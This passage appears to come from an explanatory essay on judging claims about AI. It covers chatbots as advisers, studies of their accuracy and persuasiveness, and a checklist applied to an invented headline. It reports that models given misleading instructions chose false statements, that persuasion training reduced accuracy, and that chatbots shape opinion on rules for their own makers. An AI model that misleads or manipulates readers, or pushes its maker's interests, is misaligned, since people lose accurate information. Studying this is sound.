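The proof by van Rooij and colleagues that human-level AI is intractable would have a similar problem. Lean could confirm that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples. To draw a conclusion about learning human behaviour from that result, somebody would have to state the assumption that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst of those sources. Critics could then see exactly what they had to dispute, which is a real benefit of formal proof, but Lean could not establish whether the assumption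 was true.

### Asking a chatbot

Many readers will now ask a chatbot to explain a claim about AI. It can answer follow-up questions, which an article cannot, and it usually knows more than the reader. When Carro and colleagues gave their pairs of statements to language models, without a debate or any special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true one about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%. The human participants started at around 50% or below, partly because the researchers made sure that half of them began with a false belief.

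The same models were easy to mislead. When the researchers' instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the general subject, it chose the true statement only 13% of the time. Readers normally don't see the instructions a company gives its chatbot, and an answer can sound just as fluent if the company uses them to mislead people. This result doesn't show that any company does so.

Chatbot summaries can also overgeneralise, as headlines do. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared thousands of chatbot summaries with the original scientific texts and found that the chatbots often stated results more broadly than the scientists had. The chatbot summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. A summary that turns "these models failed this test" into "AI fails at reasoning" leaves out which models and which test were involved, and readers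 need those details to judge the claim. Newer models may overgeneralise less.

Some people change their minds after talking to chatbots. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, while a comparison group talked about travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

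The opinions of people who talked with the chatbots tended to move in the same direction as those of people in the deliberative polls, which did not happen in the group that talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the influence was broadly beneficial. That is encouraging, but the comparison assumes that deliberation improves people's opinions, and it doesn't test whether what the chatbots said was true. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, one of the main benefits of deliberation, but the chatbot conversations did not.

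Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can make chatbots more persuasive on political issues by training or instructing them to persuade, and that the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

The maker's interest is a particular problem when the question is about AI. More than half of the proposals in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment were about how companies should design chatbots, so chatbots were influencing opinions about rules for their own makers. A company might gain if its chatbot said that AI is safe or that AI will soon be immensely powerful. A reader cannot tell from the answer whether either interest affected it. Asking a second company's chatbot helps less than it seems to, because the two have probably learned from much of the same text and their makers have similar interests. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall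 differences in how the six models influenced people.

Readers can reduce these problems by asking for things they can check. "Which models did the researchers test, and where does the paper say so?" is a better question than "Is this true?", because the reader can look at the passage. Readers can also ask for the best objection to the claim and the best reply to it. The experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that reading both sides may help, but questioning a one-sided adviser did not. Readers should still check the objection, since the AI-written reply to the Apple paper contained a mistake that human readers found.

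### Checking a headline

An invented news story from December 2026 has the headline "Scientists Prove AI Can Never Plan Ahead". It reports that a university team gave five language models 200 delivery-scheduling problems in the middle of 2025, and the best model solved 24 of them. The models had to answer immediately and could not use other software. The story quotes only the team's leader, who owns a company that sells scheduling software. A reader could ask about the same details in a real story.

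1. Is it a proof or an experiment? The story describes an experiment, so it does not support "prove" or "never".
2. Which systems did the team test, and when? All five models are well over a year old. The reader should look for results from current models, and if there are none, treat the question of what AI can do now as open.
3. Was the test fair? Luck is not the problem, since 24 out of 200 is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 17%. But the story doesn't say how people did under the same conditions, or whether every problem had a solution.
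4. What do critics say? The story quotes none. The reader can search for replies to the paper, or ask a chatbot for the best objection and check it against the paper.
5. Who gains if people believe it? The team's leader might sell more software, which is a reason to look for an independent repetition of the test. Readers who fear AI would gain some comfort, which is a reason for them to check more carefully.
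6. What would it mean for a takeover? Very little, because a system that schedules badly in a single answer might do it well with more time and ordinary software.

A reader can reasonably conclude from the story that five models from 2025 were bad at scheduling deliveries when they had to answer immediately without tools, but not that AI can never plan ahead.
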